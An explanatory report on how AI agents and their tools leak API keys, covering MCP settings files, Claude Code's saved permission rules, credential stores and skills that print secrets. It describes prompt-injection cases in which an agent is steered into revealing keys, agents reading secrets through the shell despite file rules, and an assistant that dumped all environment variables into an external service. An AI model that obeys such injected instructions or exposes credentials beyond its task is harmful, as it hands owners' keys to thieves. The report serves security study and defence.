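# Plaintext credential leakage by AI agents and the handling of API keys in agent tools

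## What an API key is and how an agent uses one

An API key is a secret string that a program sends to an online service so that the service will accept its requests. An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that a service takes from other programs. API keys, passwords and access tokens are all credentials, meaning anything that proves to a service who is calling. Plaintext credential leakage happens when a credential is left unencrypted and the wrong person or program gets it. Programmers have long leaked keys this way. AI agents, which are language models that act on services for their users, widen the problem because they need keys for most useful tasks, and the software around them can copy those keys into new places, such as prompts and conversation transcripts.

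### Keys and tokens

A service issues a key when a customer asks for one, usually on an account page. It then checks the key in each request against its records and bills the account the key belongs to. The key normally identifies an account or a project, not a person, so the service cannot easily tell an employee from a thief who sends the same key. Most keys have no expiry date and work until someone disables them.

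Most API keys are bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard on the subject, defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use in every way that any other holder can, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. It works like a banknote rather than a bank card with a PIN. Bearer tokens are convenient because the programmer only has to attach one line of text to each request. Some services, such as Amazon's cloud, instead give customers a secret for signing requests. The secret is never sent with the request, so someone who intercepts the request cannot extract it. But anyone who copies the file where the customer keeps the secret can sign requests as the customer.

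OAuth is a standard that lets an application act on a user's account without the user's password. Once the user approves the application's request, an authorization server issues an access token that grants a particular permission over particular data for a limited time. Jones and Hardt recommend that access tokens last an hour or less. Their sample response contains a token that expires after 3,600 seconds and a refresh token, a second secret that the application can exchange for a new access token. By contrast, an account's owner often creates an API key once, pastes it into a program and forgets about it.

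OAuth only partly solves the problem of stolen keys. Its access token is usually a bearer token too, so until it expires, a thief can do whatever the application could do with it. The owner benefits from the token's short lifetime and, if the application requested little access, its narrow scope (the set of actions and data that the credential allows). A thief who also takes the refresh token may be able to continue well after the access token expires.

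### The parts of an agent

A language model without tools only produces text. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes such a model as suggesting a list of steps that the user must carry out. An agent is a language model that a program, called the harness, runs in a loop so that the model can call tools and read the results. The harness may be a product such as Claude Code or a company's in-house equivalent. At each step, the harness sends the model its context, which is all the text the model has to work from, including instructions, the conversation, files it has read, and the output of earlier tools. The model replies with either an answer or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments. The model cannot run anything itself, so the harness runs the tool.

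Tools often come from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The protocol's documentation uses the word "server" for the program wherever it runs, and many MCP servers run on the user's own laptop. Agents can also gain abilities from skills. A skill is a package of written instructions that the agent follows, and scripts that it runs, when a task calls for them.

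Installing either one gives somebody else's code or instructions the agent's access, and criminals exploit this. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* describes a campaign that spread malware through roughly 7,600 fraudulent repositories on GitHub, the site where programmers host code. More than 800 of them posed as AI skills or MCP servers so that public registries would list them.

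### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to report a bug on GitHub, where bug reports are called issues. The agent and the GitHub MCP server it uses run on the same laptop.

1. At start-up the harness reads its settings file, finds the GitHub server listed there and launches it. The file often contains the GitHub token too. The harness passes the token along in the server's process environment, a set of named values that a program receives when it starts. In the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the environment is where local servers should get their credentials.
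2. The harness asks the server what tools it has. The reply gives each tool's name, a description and the arguments it takes, and the harness makes that list available to the model.
3. The programmer types the request, and the harness sends the context to the model. Unless the model runs locally, this trip goes to a model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic and needs a credential of its own. So there are already two secrets in play, one for GitHub and one for the model.
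4. The model returns a tool call: create an issue, in this repository, with this title and this text. Neither secret appears in it.
5. The harness intercepts the call, perhaps asks the programmer to approve it, and routes it to the GitHub server.
6. The server writes a web request to GitHub's issues endpoint (an endpoint is a network address that accepts requests) and adds the token. GitHub's sample request shows where it goes: in a header, a labelled line ahead of the request's content, after the words "Authorization: Bearer".
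7. GitHub checks that the token is valid and that it allows new issues in that repository, then creates the issue. Under Jones and Hardt's rules a service answers an expired or disabled token with error 401, and a valid token that lacks the needed permission with error 403.
8. The reply, with the new issue's number, goes back through the server to the harness, which adds it to the context. The model reads it and either tells the programmer or makes another call.

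If an MCP server is remote and uses the protocol's optional authorization scheme, the harness has to send an access token in the header of every request to it. The MCP specification forbids the server from accepting or passing on tokens meant for anyone else, so a remote server that calls GitHub needs a separate credential for those calls, kept on a machine the programmer may not control.

By the end of this one bug report, copies of a key can lie in six places.

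| Place | How a copy gets there | Who else could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Settings file | The user pastes the key in during set-up | Programs running under the user's account, including the agent's own file-reading tool |
| Process environment | The harness hands it over at launch | Programs that the server starts in turn, and often others under the same account |
| Context | The agent opens a file that contains the key, a tool prints it, or the user pastes it into the chat | The model provider, and anyone who can steer what the model writes |
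| Request header | The MCP server attaches it to each call | Any relay that decrypts the traffic on its way |
| Log or transcript | Some program records a request, an error message or the whole conversation | Whoever can open the record, for as long as it exists |
| Receiving server | The key arrives with the request | The server's operators, and anyone who has broken in |

Two of these are older than agents. Jones and Hardt warned in 2012 that a token placed in a web address tends to end up in browser histories and server logs, and that traffic may travel unprotected between the machine that decrypts it and the machine that answers the request. The Model Context Protocol accordingly bans tokens from web addresses. The agent's context is the new entry. By design, the key never reaches the context in the eight steps above, but an agent with a general command line can put it there by printing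 the settings file while looking for something else. Some designs therefore move the key out of the agent's reach, into a separate program called a broker that adds it to outgoing requests.

### Text written by strangers

An ordinary program that files GitHub issues does what its author wrote. It may copy a stranger's comment from one place to another, but the comment can't change what the program does unless the code has a bug. In an agent, the model that decides what to do next also reads text written by strangers. Suppose the agent in the example first searches existing issues for duplicates. Anyone with a GitHub account can comment on a public project, and one comment might ask any AI reading it to post the contents of its settings file as a reply. If the model complies, the harness receives a well-formed tool call and carries it out like any other. Text from an outsider that the model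 takes as an instruction is called a prompt injection.

Prompt injection resembles an older problem with databases, in which text typed into a web form ended up running as a database command. Programmers dealt with that by sending the command and the data separately, so that the data could not run as a command. Harnesses try something similar when they mark which text came from the user and which from a tool, and developers train models to give tool output less authority. But the model processes these marks as more input, and nothing guarantees that it will follow them. The harm then depends mostly on what the agent can reach. The security company Bitsight notes that prompt injection creates greater risk when agents can open files, run commands or call a company's internal tools. An agent that can open files or run commands can reach a key in a settings file.

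### Exposure, disclosure and misuse

People use "leak" for three different things. Exposure means that someone who should not have a secret could read it. Disclosure is an act that gives the secret to such a person. Misuse is using the credential without the owner's permission. A theft in March 2026 involved all three, and the victim, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, published the details.

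METR (2026) describes a researcher who ran agents on a personal cloud machine behind a Google login. The machine held an API key for METR's general account with a model provider. The app on it was "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI wrote it with little human checking, and a flaw in it silently switched the login off. For several days, anyone on the internet could reach the agents. METR suspects that the attacker found the site by searching lists of newly registered websites for words related to language models. The attacker then prompted an agent to reveal its model-provider key. With the login off, the attacker could address the agent as its user and did not need to hide instructions in a web page. The misuse of the key lasted three weeks.

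These stages do not always occur together. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) describes an intrusion, disclosed by Microsoft in November 2026, that skipped the middle stage. An attacker's AI agent searched public GitHub, found a company's application secret and signed in with it, so nobody had to trick a system into revealing the secret. Five minutes after starting the search, the agent was pulling data from the company's Azure Key Vault, a store for further secrets. In a test by researchers at the security company GitGuardian, an agent found eight of nine credentials planted in a simulated repository, but the model declined to use any of them. Exposed keys do not always lead to damage, but an owner has little reason to expect that a thief's model will also decline to use them.

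### What a stolen key costs its owner

If a leaked key gives access to a data store, the owner loses data. If it gives access to an AI model, the immediate loss is money, because providers bill by use and someone else's use of the key looks like the owner's.

Bitsight's researchers followed this trade through thousands of posts on 16 underground forums between February and August 2026. Help Net Security reports that they found a seller on a restricted forum marketing MONST3R-AI, a tool that probes other people's systems for weaknesses. The seller hosts no model, so the buyer pastes stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys into a panel, sets a budget cap and supplies a list of targets. The keys' owners pay for the scans. METR, by contrast, had no way to put a spending limit on its own key at the time. The seller's dashboard shows 1,072 findings across 199 scanned machines, which Bitsight could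 not verify. Bitsight thinks the tool would be effective even if only a small share of the findings were accurate, and it expects criminals to start selling stolen keys specifically for use in such scanners.

A criminal's advertisement is better evidence of the business model than of whether the tool works, and Amazon has since described an operation that ran on the same principle. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, agents began taking keys from exposed AI applications on 3 October 2026 and pooled the ones that worked, using them to pay for the model use needed to find more. Amazon learned this from working records that the agents sent to decoy servers it had set up to look like AI services. It disrupted the campaign on 5 November. Amazon cautions that the attackers did not necessarily breach every target in the records.

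This market may not keep growing. On the same forums, Bitsight saw skilled attackers moving to open-weights models, which they can download and run without a provider checking requests or banning accounts. One reseller offered such a model at $0.053 per million input tokens (the chunks of text by which providers bill), against $1.12 from the official service. Cheap, unsupervised models should reduce demand for stolen access, but prices so far suggest otherwise. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that Google's threat researchers found the average advertised price of a stolen AI account more than doubled during 2026. That figure is for accounts, not keys alone, but it suggests that buyers still want the paid models.

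The reported sums range from a few hundred dollars to nearly $1 million. The thief in the METR case used about $600,000 in credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free. METR therefore didn't lose that money, but it also had no bill from which to notice the theft, and its staff were used to heavy traffic from their own experiments. KPMG, the consultancy, retells the case of a three-person team in Mexico that usually paid Google $180 a month and ran up more than $82,000 in 48 hours after someone stole its key. Okta, which sells login systems, mentions one organisation that lost nearly $1 million and a software architect who faced a $25,000 bill. These cases made the news, and a typical loss is probably smaller. When attackers broke into OpenCode Console, a service that manages users' AI keys, in October 2026, affected users reported charges from a few hundred dollars to more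 than $1,000, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026).

The bill is the easiest harm from a stolen key to undo, if the provider agrees to waive it. Google's researchers point out that a stolen key shifts attribution as well as cost, so the provider records a MONST3R-AI buyer's scans under the name of the key's owner. Okta says some providers now respond to suspected abuse by logging the affected customer out and removing the payment card, which limits the damage but stops the customer's legitimate work. METR had to revoke the researcher's access, replace every credential on the machine, wipe a laptop and bring in consultants to confirm that the thief had taken only the one key.

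## Keys kept in readable files

Agent tools usually keep the keys they reuse between sessions in an ordinary text file in the user's home folder. This is plaintext storage, which means keeping a credential on disk in a form that anyone who opens the file can read without another secret. The term describes only the form of the credential. Far more people can reach a plaintext key on a public website than one in a file with restricted access, and most of the disagreement about plaintext storage is about that difference in access.

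### What counts as plaintext storage

A hard-coded key is written into the program itself, so everyone who gets a copy of the program gets the key. In *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched 9,403 MCP servers for mistakes in their use of cryptography and found hard-coded model-provider keys that a thief could have used immediately to run up charges. A key in a private settings file is also in plaintext, but it isn't distributed with the program. Companies that scan for leaked keys use "hard-coded" more loosely, for any literal key in a published file.

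An environment variable is held in a running program's memory and disappears when the program stops, but the key it contains may also be stored in a file. In a typical harness, the settings file has an "env" block for each MCP server, where the user can put either the key itself or the name of a variable that the harness looks up at launch. A key pasted there sits in plaintext on disk, even though the server receives it as an environment variable. Astrix's *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (2025) reports that 79% of API keys are passed to MCP servers through environment variables, but this figure doesn't show how many are also stored in readable files. Many probably are, since Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* cites the company's earlier finding that such values often end up in container images, logs and .env files, which are text files that list a project's variables.

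Restricting a file to its owner keeps other accounts from reading it, but its contents are still plaintext, and every program the owner runs can normally read them.

Operating systems can instead keep secrets encrypted in a credential store. The main ones are Keychain on macOS, Credential Manager on Windows, and GNOME Keyring or KWallet on Linux. The operating system provides a secret when a program in the owner's login session requests it, but someone who copies the store's file from the disk gets only encrypted data.

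### What Trail of Bits found, and what has changed

macOS and Linux attach nine permission bits to every file: three for its owner, three for a named group of accounts and three for everyone else. Each set of three has one bit for reading, one for writing and one for running the file as a program. A file listing shows them as letters, so "-rw-r--r--" means that the owner can read and write and everyone else can only read. Programmers also write the bits as three digits, adding 4 for read, 2 for write and 1 for run. The file above has mode 644. Mode 600 shuts out everyone but the owner, and 777 lets everyone do everything.

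In April 2025, the security company Trail of Bits reported in *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* that the settings file of Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, had mode 644 on a Mac, which lets any account on the machine read it. The application keeps the keys for its MCP servers in that file, and the official servers for GitLab, Postgres and Google Maps all took their keys from it. Two coding tools, Cursor and Windsurf, saved whole conversations, including any keys the user had typed, in logs that any account could read.

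Trail of Bits concluded that any user of the machine could read the Claude Desktop file. This is slightly overstated for a Mac, where other accounts normally can't get into the Library folder that contains the file, even if the file's own permissions would let them read it. The folder restriction doesn't stop programs running under the owner's account.

The worst case was a community-made server for Figma, a design tool. Users could set their Figma token by asking the agent to do it, which put the token in the conversation. The server then wrote the token to a file in the home folder, using a function that requests mode 666 by default. The operating system removes any permission bits listed in the user's "umask" setting. Under the common umask of 022, the file ends up as 644, and every account on the machine can read the token. Under a umask of 0, every account can also overwrite it. An attacker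 could then, without reading the token, replace it with one for their own Figma account, and the victim's agent would keep saving confidential designs there.

A year later, Netwrix, which sells security software, reviewed 14 AI tools in *Your AI coding assistant is leaking secrets* (2026). It listed Claude Desktop's settings file as plaintext and often still mode 644. It also listed Cursor's readable logs as a known issue, though this may repeat the 2025 finding rather than report a new test. Windsurf keeps its MCP settings in a file with the same layout as Claude Desktop's.

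Claude Code protects its own login tokens better, storing them in Keychain on a Mac and in a file with mode 600 on Linux. But under WSL, which runs Linux programs inside Windows, the Windows copy of the file appears to Linux programs with mode 777 by default.

Vendors seem to take more care of their own logins than of the keys their users hold for other services. Cline, a coding extension for the editor VS Code, keeps its model-provider keys in the editor's encrypted storage but writes MCP keys to a plaintext file. If the user has turned on VS Code's Settings Sync, the feature uploads that file to GitHub's cloud. Set-up guides encourage users to keep keys in plaintext files. According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), the quick-start pages of popular MCP servers show the key inside the configuration file. The VS Code documentation now warns users not to assume that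 a personal configuration file is a secret store.

### How "don't ask again" put keys on GitHub

Claude Code asks before it runs most shell commands. Because people tire of answering, the prompt offers "Yes, and don't ask again". If the user picks that option, Claude Code saves a rule in the project's .claude/settings.local.json file and from then on runs matching commands without asking. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* shows two such rules, a pattern that covers any command to run the project's tests and a word-for-word copy of a web request, including the access token in its header.

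A key ends up in a readable file when someone, usually the agent, puts it in a command and the user permanently approves that command, which is then saved. Christian (2026), in *37 Credentials in a JSON File I Thought Was Just Config*, describes finding 37 credentials in a file that also synced between machines. Christian suggests setting the key as an environment variable beforehand, so that the saved command never contains its value.

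This would matter little if the file stayed on the laptop. To help keep it there, Claude Code adds the file's name, when first creating it, to the developer's personal list of files that Git, the version-control program, should ignore. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* quotes the security company Apiiro as saying that this list does not cover a folder that becomes a repository later, a clone on another machine or a file that someone has already committed. Claude Code also does not add the name to the project's own ignore list, which would travel with the code.

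Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on the forum Hacker News that people must have created the public copies by hand and checked them in, because the harness excludes the file when it creates it. But Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports that GitGuardian reviewed about 3,000 appearances of secrets in the file and found every one inside a rule of exactly the form that the permission prompt writes. Apiiro found secrets in the current file in 1,105 repositories, and in 539 of those, Claude had co-authored a commit that changed the file. Some of those commits may have changed only harmless lines, so Claude did not necessarily commit the secrets in all 539. Still, the harness plainly wrote the rules, and people did not always check them in themselves.

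Cherny also said the team would try basic secret scanning, but conceded that it might not fix the problem. Users had been reporting the problem since August 2025, according to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*. Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with two current models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and attributes it to the harness, so a better model alone would not fix it.

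### Counting the published keys

Several companies have counted keys in public copies of agent configuration files, and their totals differ by a factor of twenty because they counted different things. Apiiro examined copies of the Claude Code settings file that were public on GitHub in the first days of November 2026. GitGuardian's count, published the same month, covered every version of that file pushed since January 2025. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* describes a search for the same file inside packages on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript code. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) gives the results of that search. Hush Security studied files that list a user's MCP servers, as Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* recounts. GitGuardian had also counted keys in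 MCP files, for the calendar year 2025.

| Counted by | Searched | Found | Keys that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apiiro | 104,185 current copies of the Claude Code settings file | 1,379 secrets in 1,122 files | Not tested |
| GitGuardian, November 2026 | Every pushed version of that file since January 2025 | 31,088 credentials in 23,276 projects | 5,343 |
| Lakera | 428 copies of that file, found in about 46,500 npm packages | Live credentials in 33 files | All of those counted |
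| Hush Security | About 82,000 MCP configuration files on GitHub | A literal credential in 12% of credential slots | Not tested |
| GitGuardian, 2025 | MCP configuration files on GitHub | 24,008 secrets | 2,117 |

Cybernews leads its account of Apiiro's study with a total of 2,539 secrets. That total includes the 1,379 found in current copies of the "don't ask again" file, plus secrets from older versions of the file, a shared settings file that teams commit on purpose, and saved transcripts of agent sessions. The smaller number is the better measure of what the "don't ask again" file alone was exposing at the time. More than a third of the 1,379 gave direct access to a database, and one was the owner's password for the database of a medical-records application. Apiiro rightly did not try any of the secrets, so it is unclear how many worked, though one organisation it warned confirmed that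 its key had been live.

GitGuardian's larger count suggests that monthly leaks through the file have passed their peak, falling from 12,535 in April 2026 to 959 by October. The company doesn't know why and says Anthropic would have to explain the drop. GitGuardian's researchers also found 613 secrets in public Docker images, which are packaged programs ready to run, including one Cloudflare token that appeared in 559 versions of a single image. Deleting the file from the project doesn't remove the copies in those images.

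Such keys are hard to find automatically. Some scanners look for a provider's known format, such as a fixed prefix. Others measure Shannon entropy, the average unpredictability of a string's characters, as H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is character i's share of the string. A string of 32 different characters scores 5 bits per character. The password "sunshine" scores 2.5, lower than the word "password" at 2.75, so a scanner with a threshold low enough to catch "sunshine" would also flag many ordinary words. Passwords typed into commands tend to have similarly low entropy. Of Apiiro's 1,122 files, the popular scanner gitleaks flagged 564, TruffleHog flagged 643, and neither flagged 215.

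Credentials were easier for Hush Security to find because MCP files have labelled places for them. Its researchers classified each environment value and authentication header as a literal key, a reference to a variable, a prompt to the user, a reference to a secret manager, a placeholder or empty. When a literal value had no recognisable format, they judged whether it was a secret by its field name, length, entropy and character pattern. Values identified this way made up 55% of the hard-coded secrets. Some of these identifications are guesses, though Hush found hardly any non-secrets among them.

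Hush treats its figures as lower bounds because GitHub's code search covers only each project's default branch, leaves out forks and limits the number of results per query. Some of the keys may have stopped working before the researchers saw them. The 12% is not directly comparable with Apiiro's 1.1% of files, because MCP files, unlike lists of approved commands, have slots meant for credentials. Hush also found that many of the keys had broad permissions and no expiry date.

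### Whether AI-assisted commits leak more because of the AI

GitGuardian's annual report found 28.65 million new secrets across all of public GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Among Claude Code commits (those that list Claude as co-author), 3.2% leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits.

A common explanation for the leaks is speed. Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025* argues that faster code production means faster creation of credentials, so no one assistant is uniquely careless. This is a reasonable explanation for the total number of leaks, but not for a higher rate per commit. Someone who makes twice as many commits of the same kind leaks twice as many keys, so the rate stays the same unless speed also changes what is in the commits.

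From April 2025, the average Claude-assisted commit had about twice as many lines as a human one. If keys appear at a constant rate per line, that would produce about twice as many leaks per commit, which is roughly the whole gap. The timing also fits, since by December the two kinds of commit were about the same length and the leak rate of Claude-assisted commits had dropped from a peak of 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August to 13, level with human commits. GitGuardian notes that the drop coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, but the rate had already started falling by then.

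Other explanations are possible. People who adopted a coding agent early in 2025 may have been building things that need many keys, such as applications that call AI services, or may have been new to programming and less careful. GitGuardian identifies AI help by the tool's signature on the commit, so it counts AI-written commits without a signature as human, which makes the human rate harder to interpret. Its yearly average of 32 per 1,000 is also higher than any of its monthly rates, which never went above 31, so it must have counted the two differently.

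GitGuardian's data show an association between using the tool and leaking credentials in mid-2025, but it was gone by December, and commit length could account for most of it. The data don't compare leaks per line for the same developers on the same projects before and after they adopted the tool, as a fair comparison would. The evidence about the settings file is stronger, because Apiiro could make the harness write a key into it on demand.

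### The argument against plaintext, and the "already won" objection

The case against plaintext storage has four premises:

1. Agent tools keep users' keys on disk in plaintext.
2. Whoever reads such a file can use the keys in it.
3. People and programs that the owner never meant to trust can read the file.
4. A different way of storing the keys would have stopped at least some of those readers.

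If all four hold, plaintext storage exposes users to avoidable theft. The Trail of Bits and Netwrix findings support the claim that tools store keys this way. Most of the keys are bearer tokens, so anyone who reads a working key can use it. Many no longer work, though, and only about one in six of the credentials in GitGuardian's November count worked when GitGuardian found them.

Critics usually accept all this but argue that another kind of storage would not help. They say that someone who can read a user's files is generally running a program under the user's account. That program can also record keystrokes, copy the browser's login cookies, replace the harness with a modified one or request the key from the credential store, so in their view encrypting one file changes nothing.

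The objection is mostly right about malware that stays on the machine, but some thefts are less thorough. Shai-Hulud 2, malware that spread through npm packages in November 2025, collected environment files and scanned the disk for secrets as the packages installed. GitGuardian analysed the data stolen from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. That kind of scan would have missed a key held only in a credential store. But each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so moving one copy into a store would have helped little.

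The objection is weaker wherever somebody can read files without running programs, such as through a file-reading bug. Smithery, a registry that hosts MCP servers for other people, had a flaw that let outsiders read files outside the folder the service was supposed to stay in. GitGuardian's researchers showed that the flaw exposed a token with more permissions than it needed, which allowed them to run code on more than 3,000 hosted servers. In this case, reading a file led to control of the servers, whereas the objection assumes that an attacker has control first.

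Backups and synchronisation copy the file to places the owner may have forgotten, as with Cline's file and Christian's. This risk is indirect, since a thief must still get into the backup. On a shared machine, another account may be able to open the file, which mode 600 prevents without encryption. Few laptops have a second user, so this protection matters more on servers.

Keys in readable files can leak without anyone breaking into the owner's machine. GitGuardian found credentials in the settings files of 23,276 projects in published repositories. Storing a key in Keychain would not always have prevented this. An agent could fetch the key and put it in a command, and if the user permanently approved that command, the key would be saved in the settings file. Referring to the key by name in the command would have helped.

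Agents are another risk to these keys because they routinely read files and take in text written by strangers. Telling an agent to stay away from a file is unreliable, as eve.gd's *Claude Code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (2026) reports. Formal rules work better but leave gaps. If a rule blocks only the file-reading tool, the agent can still read the file through the shell, and jankovd points out in *Claude Code can read your plaintext secrets* that one would have to list every shell command that can print a file. Jankovd found that a sandbox, in which the operating system refuses access to the file, works better, but still advises against keeping plaintext secrets in the project.

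Microsoft found a related gap in the version of Claude Code that runs automatically on GitHub projects. The harness removed secrets from the environment of shell commands, but the file-reading tool had no such protection. Linux presents a program's environment as a readable file, so the tool could read the project's Anthropic key from it. Anthropic has since blocked access to such files. Someone who steers an agent by prompt injection can therefore make it read files from inside the user's account without installing anything, and moving the key from a file to an environment variable would not have stopped the agent from reading it. Okta has tested whether an agent will then pass on what it has read.

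### Credential stores and "always allow"

Trail of Bits recommends that MCP servers use OAuth where the service supports it and the operating system's credential store where it doesn't. It regards tightening file permissions by hand as a last resort. The protection a credential store provides depends on what it checks before it releases a key.

Keychain keeps a list, for each entry, of the programs that may read it. When any other program tries to read the entry, macOS shows a dialog in which the user can refuse, allow the request once or always allow it. "Always allow" adds the program to the list, so the dialog doesn't appear again. Windows Credential Manager and GNOME Keyring normally have no such step, so once the user has logged in, any program running under the account can read any entry.

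On a Mac, the protection depends on which program the user has approved. If that program is the harness, and only the harness's own code fetches the key, a separate program that the agent starts from the shell will still trigger the approval dialog. Often, though, the approved program is a general-purpose one, such as Apple's command-line tool for reading Keychain or the Python interpreter, and the approval covers anything done with it. An agent with a shell can then run Apple's tool to read the key, and because the tool is already approved, macOS releases the key as text into the agent's context.

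VS Code has the same weakness by design. It encrypts its extensions' secrets and keeps the key in the credential store, but extensions run unsandboxed with the editor's permissions. Netwrix concludes that any malicious extension can decrypt other extensions' secrets, and that the encryption protects against someone who copies the disk but not against a program running as the same user.

| Who is trying to read the key | Plaintext file | Credential store | Keychain, with a general-purpose program always allowed |
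|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with a backup or published copy of the file | Gets the key | Gets encrypted data | Gets encrypted data |
| Another account on the machine | Gets the key if the permission bits allow | Refused | Refused |
| An outsider using a file-reading bug | Gets the key | Gets encrypted data | Gets encrypted data |
| Malware under the user's account | Gets the key | Triggers a dialog on a Mac; usually gets the key elsewhere | Gets the key |
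| The agent, through its shell | Gets the key unless a sandbox blocks the file | Triggers a dialog on a Mac; usually gets the key elsewhere | Gets the key |

A credential store set to always allow access still prevents leaks through stray copies of the file, and researchers have counted thousands of those leaks. But it protects the key from the agent hardly better than plaintext does, and it can be worse if the user believes the agent can't reach the key. Refusing the "always" option restores the check and brings up a dialog at every use. The Claude Code settings file records the permanent approvals that people grant to avoid such repeated dialogs.

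Many agents also run on machines with no user present. Of the machines that Shai-Hulud 2 compromised, 59% were automated build servers. Desktop credential stores depend on a user's login session, which these machines usually lack, so tools fall back on storing keys in readable files. GitHub Copilot uses the credential store on Windows and macOS, but writes its token to a plaintext file on a Linux machine that has no keyring.

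## Keys that enter the model's context

When an agent reads a key from a settings file or runs a command that prints one, the key enters the text the harness sends to the model in plaintext. Disk encryption doesn't prevent this, because the operating system decrypts the file for the program that reads it. An encrypted connection protects the key only in transit between two machines. The provider's software must decrypt the request before the model can process it, so the key ends up readable on someone else's computer.

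When a key enters the model's context, several companies can often read it. Many developers reach models through a router, a service that gives them access to many models through one account and forwards each request to a company that runs the model. Xcitium's *Malicious LLM Routers* (2026) explains that a router ends the customer's encrypted connection and so has access to everything that passes between agent and model, including credentials. The router then opens a new encrypted connection to the next company. This encryption protects the prompt from eavesdroppers on the network, but each company on the route can read all of it.

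The harness also sends the key repeatedly, because the context at each step normally includes the output of earlier tools. If a tool prints a key at step 5 of a 60-step task, all 55 later requests contain the key unless the harness trims the conversation.

### How a key gets there

The simplest way for a key to enter the model's context is for the user to put it in the chat. A programmer pastes in code that doesn't work and forgets that it contains a key, or an agent asks for a key during set-up and the user types it in.

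Developers also write keys into text that the model always receives, such as the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation), a tool's description, or a skill's instructions. This makes it easy to let the model call a service, but it puts the key in every user's context from the first step, even when the task doesn't need it. Any of those users can ask the model to repeat the key.

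The agent can also read the key from a file. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case that the security company NordLayer observed with its monitoring product, AI Scout. A quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions required the assistant to get a GitLab access token from an environment file that also held production passwords, a token for the internal human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the entire file in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time the contents went to an external AI service.

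Then the assistant started work in a fresh copy of the project, which had no such file, so it retrieved all of the computer's environment variables. This exposed more passwords. Afterwards it admitted in the session that it had leaked secrets into the tool output and recommended rotating them.

Nobody attacked this company, and TechRadar reports no misuse of the credentials. The engineer gave an ordinary instruction, and the assistant got the token from the place the project had specified. NordLayer's Vakaris Noreika says the leak recurred partly because agents don't retain rules between sessions, and that engineers often tell assistants to fetch credentials directly. Moving the GitLab token into its own file would have kept the other credentials out of the ten sessions, but it would not have prevented the dump of environment variables. It would have been better for the assistant to refer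 to the token by a variable name in its commands, so that the value never entered the context.

The remaining way in is a tool that prints the key, and it is the one that researchers have measured best.

### Debug output in agent skills

In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how often skills leak the credentials they handle. They counted a leak whenever a credential reached a recipient or channel that the skill had not declared and did not need for its stated job. A skill that sends an OpenAI key only to OpenAI therefore does not leak it, but one that also prints the key does.

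The researchers took a snapshot of SkillsMP, a large marketplace for skills, on 12 February 2026. They drew a random tenth of its 170,226 skills and narrowed that sample in four stages.

| Stage | Skills left |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 17,022 |
| Keyword search of instructions and code | 8,679 |
| Closer automatic analysis of the matches | 3,156 |
| Sandbox runs with mock keys | 1,427 |
| Manual review | 520 |

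The keyword search covered terms such as the prefixes of well-known API keys and variable names containing "SECRET". It matched far too much because any skill that needs a key will mention one, so the researchers next checked what each skill did with the credential. In written instructions, they kept a match if a word such as "token" appeared within three sentences of a verb such as "send" or "log", or if the passage resembled a prompt injection or an attempt to persuade someone to reveal a key. In code, they kept a match if the program passed the credential directly to a function that sends data over the network or writes to a log or file.

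The researchers ran the remaining skills in isolated containers with Claude Code as the agent. Each container held mock keys in the places a real user would put them: environment variables, configuration files and the skill's own settings. Every mock key carried a marker unique to its skill, so the researchers could trace a leak to its origin. In the benign condition, the agent received a normal request based on the skill's advertised purpose. In the adversarial condition, the outside content that the skill processed, such as a web page, also contained an instruction to output the API key. The researchers ran each condition three times because agents' behavior varies between runs. They flagged a skill if a suspicious sign appeared in at least two benign runs or at least one adversarial run.

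Three of the researchers then reviewed all 1,427 flagged skills by hand, comparing what each skill claimed to do with what it did. They cleared 907 whose use of the credential was declared and necessary. They attributed 437 of the remaining 520 to negligence and 83 to malice. They agreed closely (mean Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

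The 520 skills had 1,708 separate issues between them. Negligence accounted for 1,371 of these, and they fall into four groups:

| Cause | Issues | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Printing credentials in logs, debug output or responses | 1,007 | 352 |
| Writing credentials into code, documentation or configuration files | 249 | 107 |
| Passing credentials insecurely, for example as command-line arguments | 110 | 77 |
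| Leaving credentials in shell history, caches or temporary files | 5 | 5 |

Printing is the main way keys enter the model's context because the harness adds whatever a script prints to that context. Programmers often print a value, such as a login token, to check that their code works, and sometimes forget to delete the line. This does little harm on the programmer's own screen, but in an agent it sends the token to the model provider on every later step. One skill for Google Workspace printed both an access token and a refresh token, and the researchers confirmed in the sandbox that an outsider could extract them by prompt injection.

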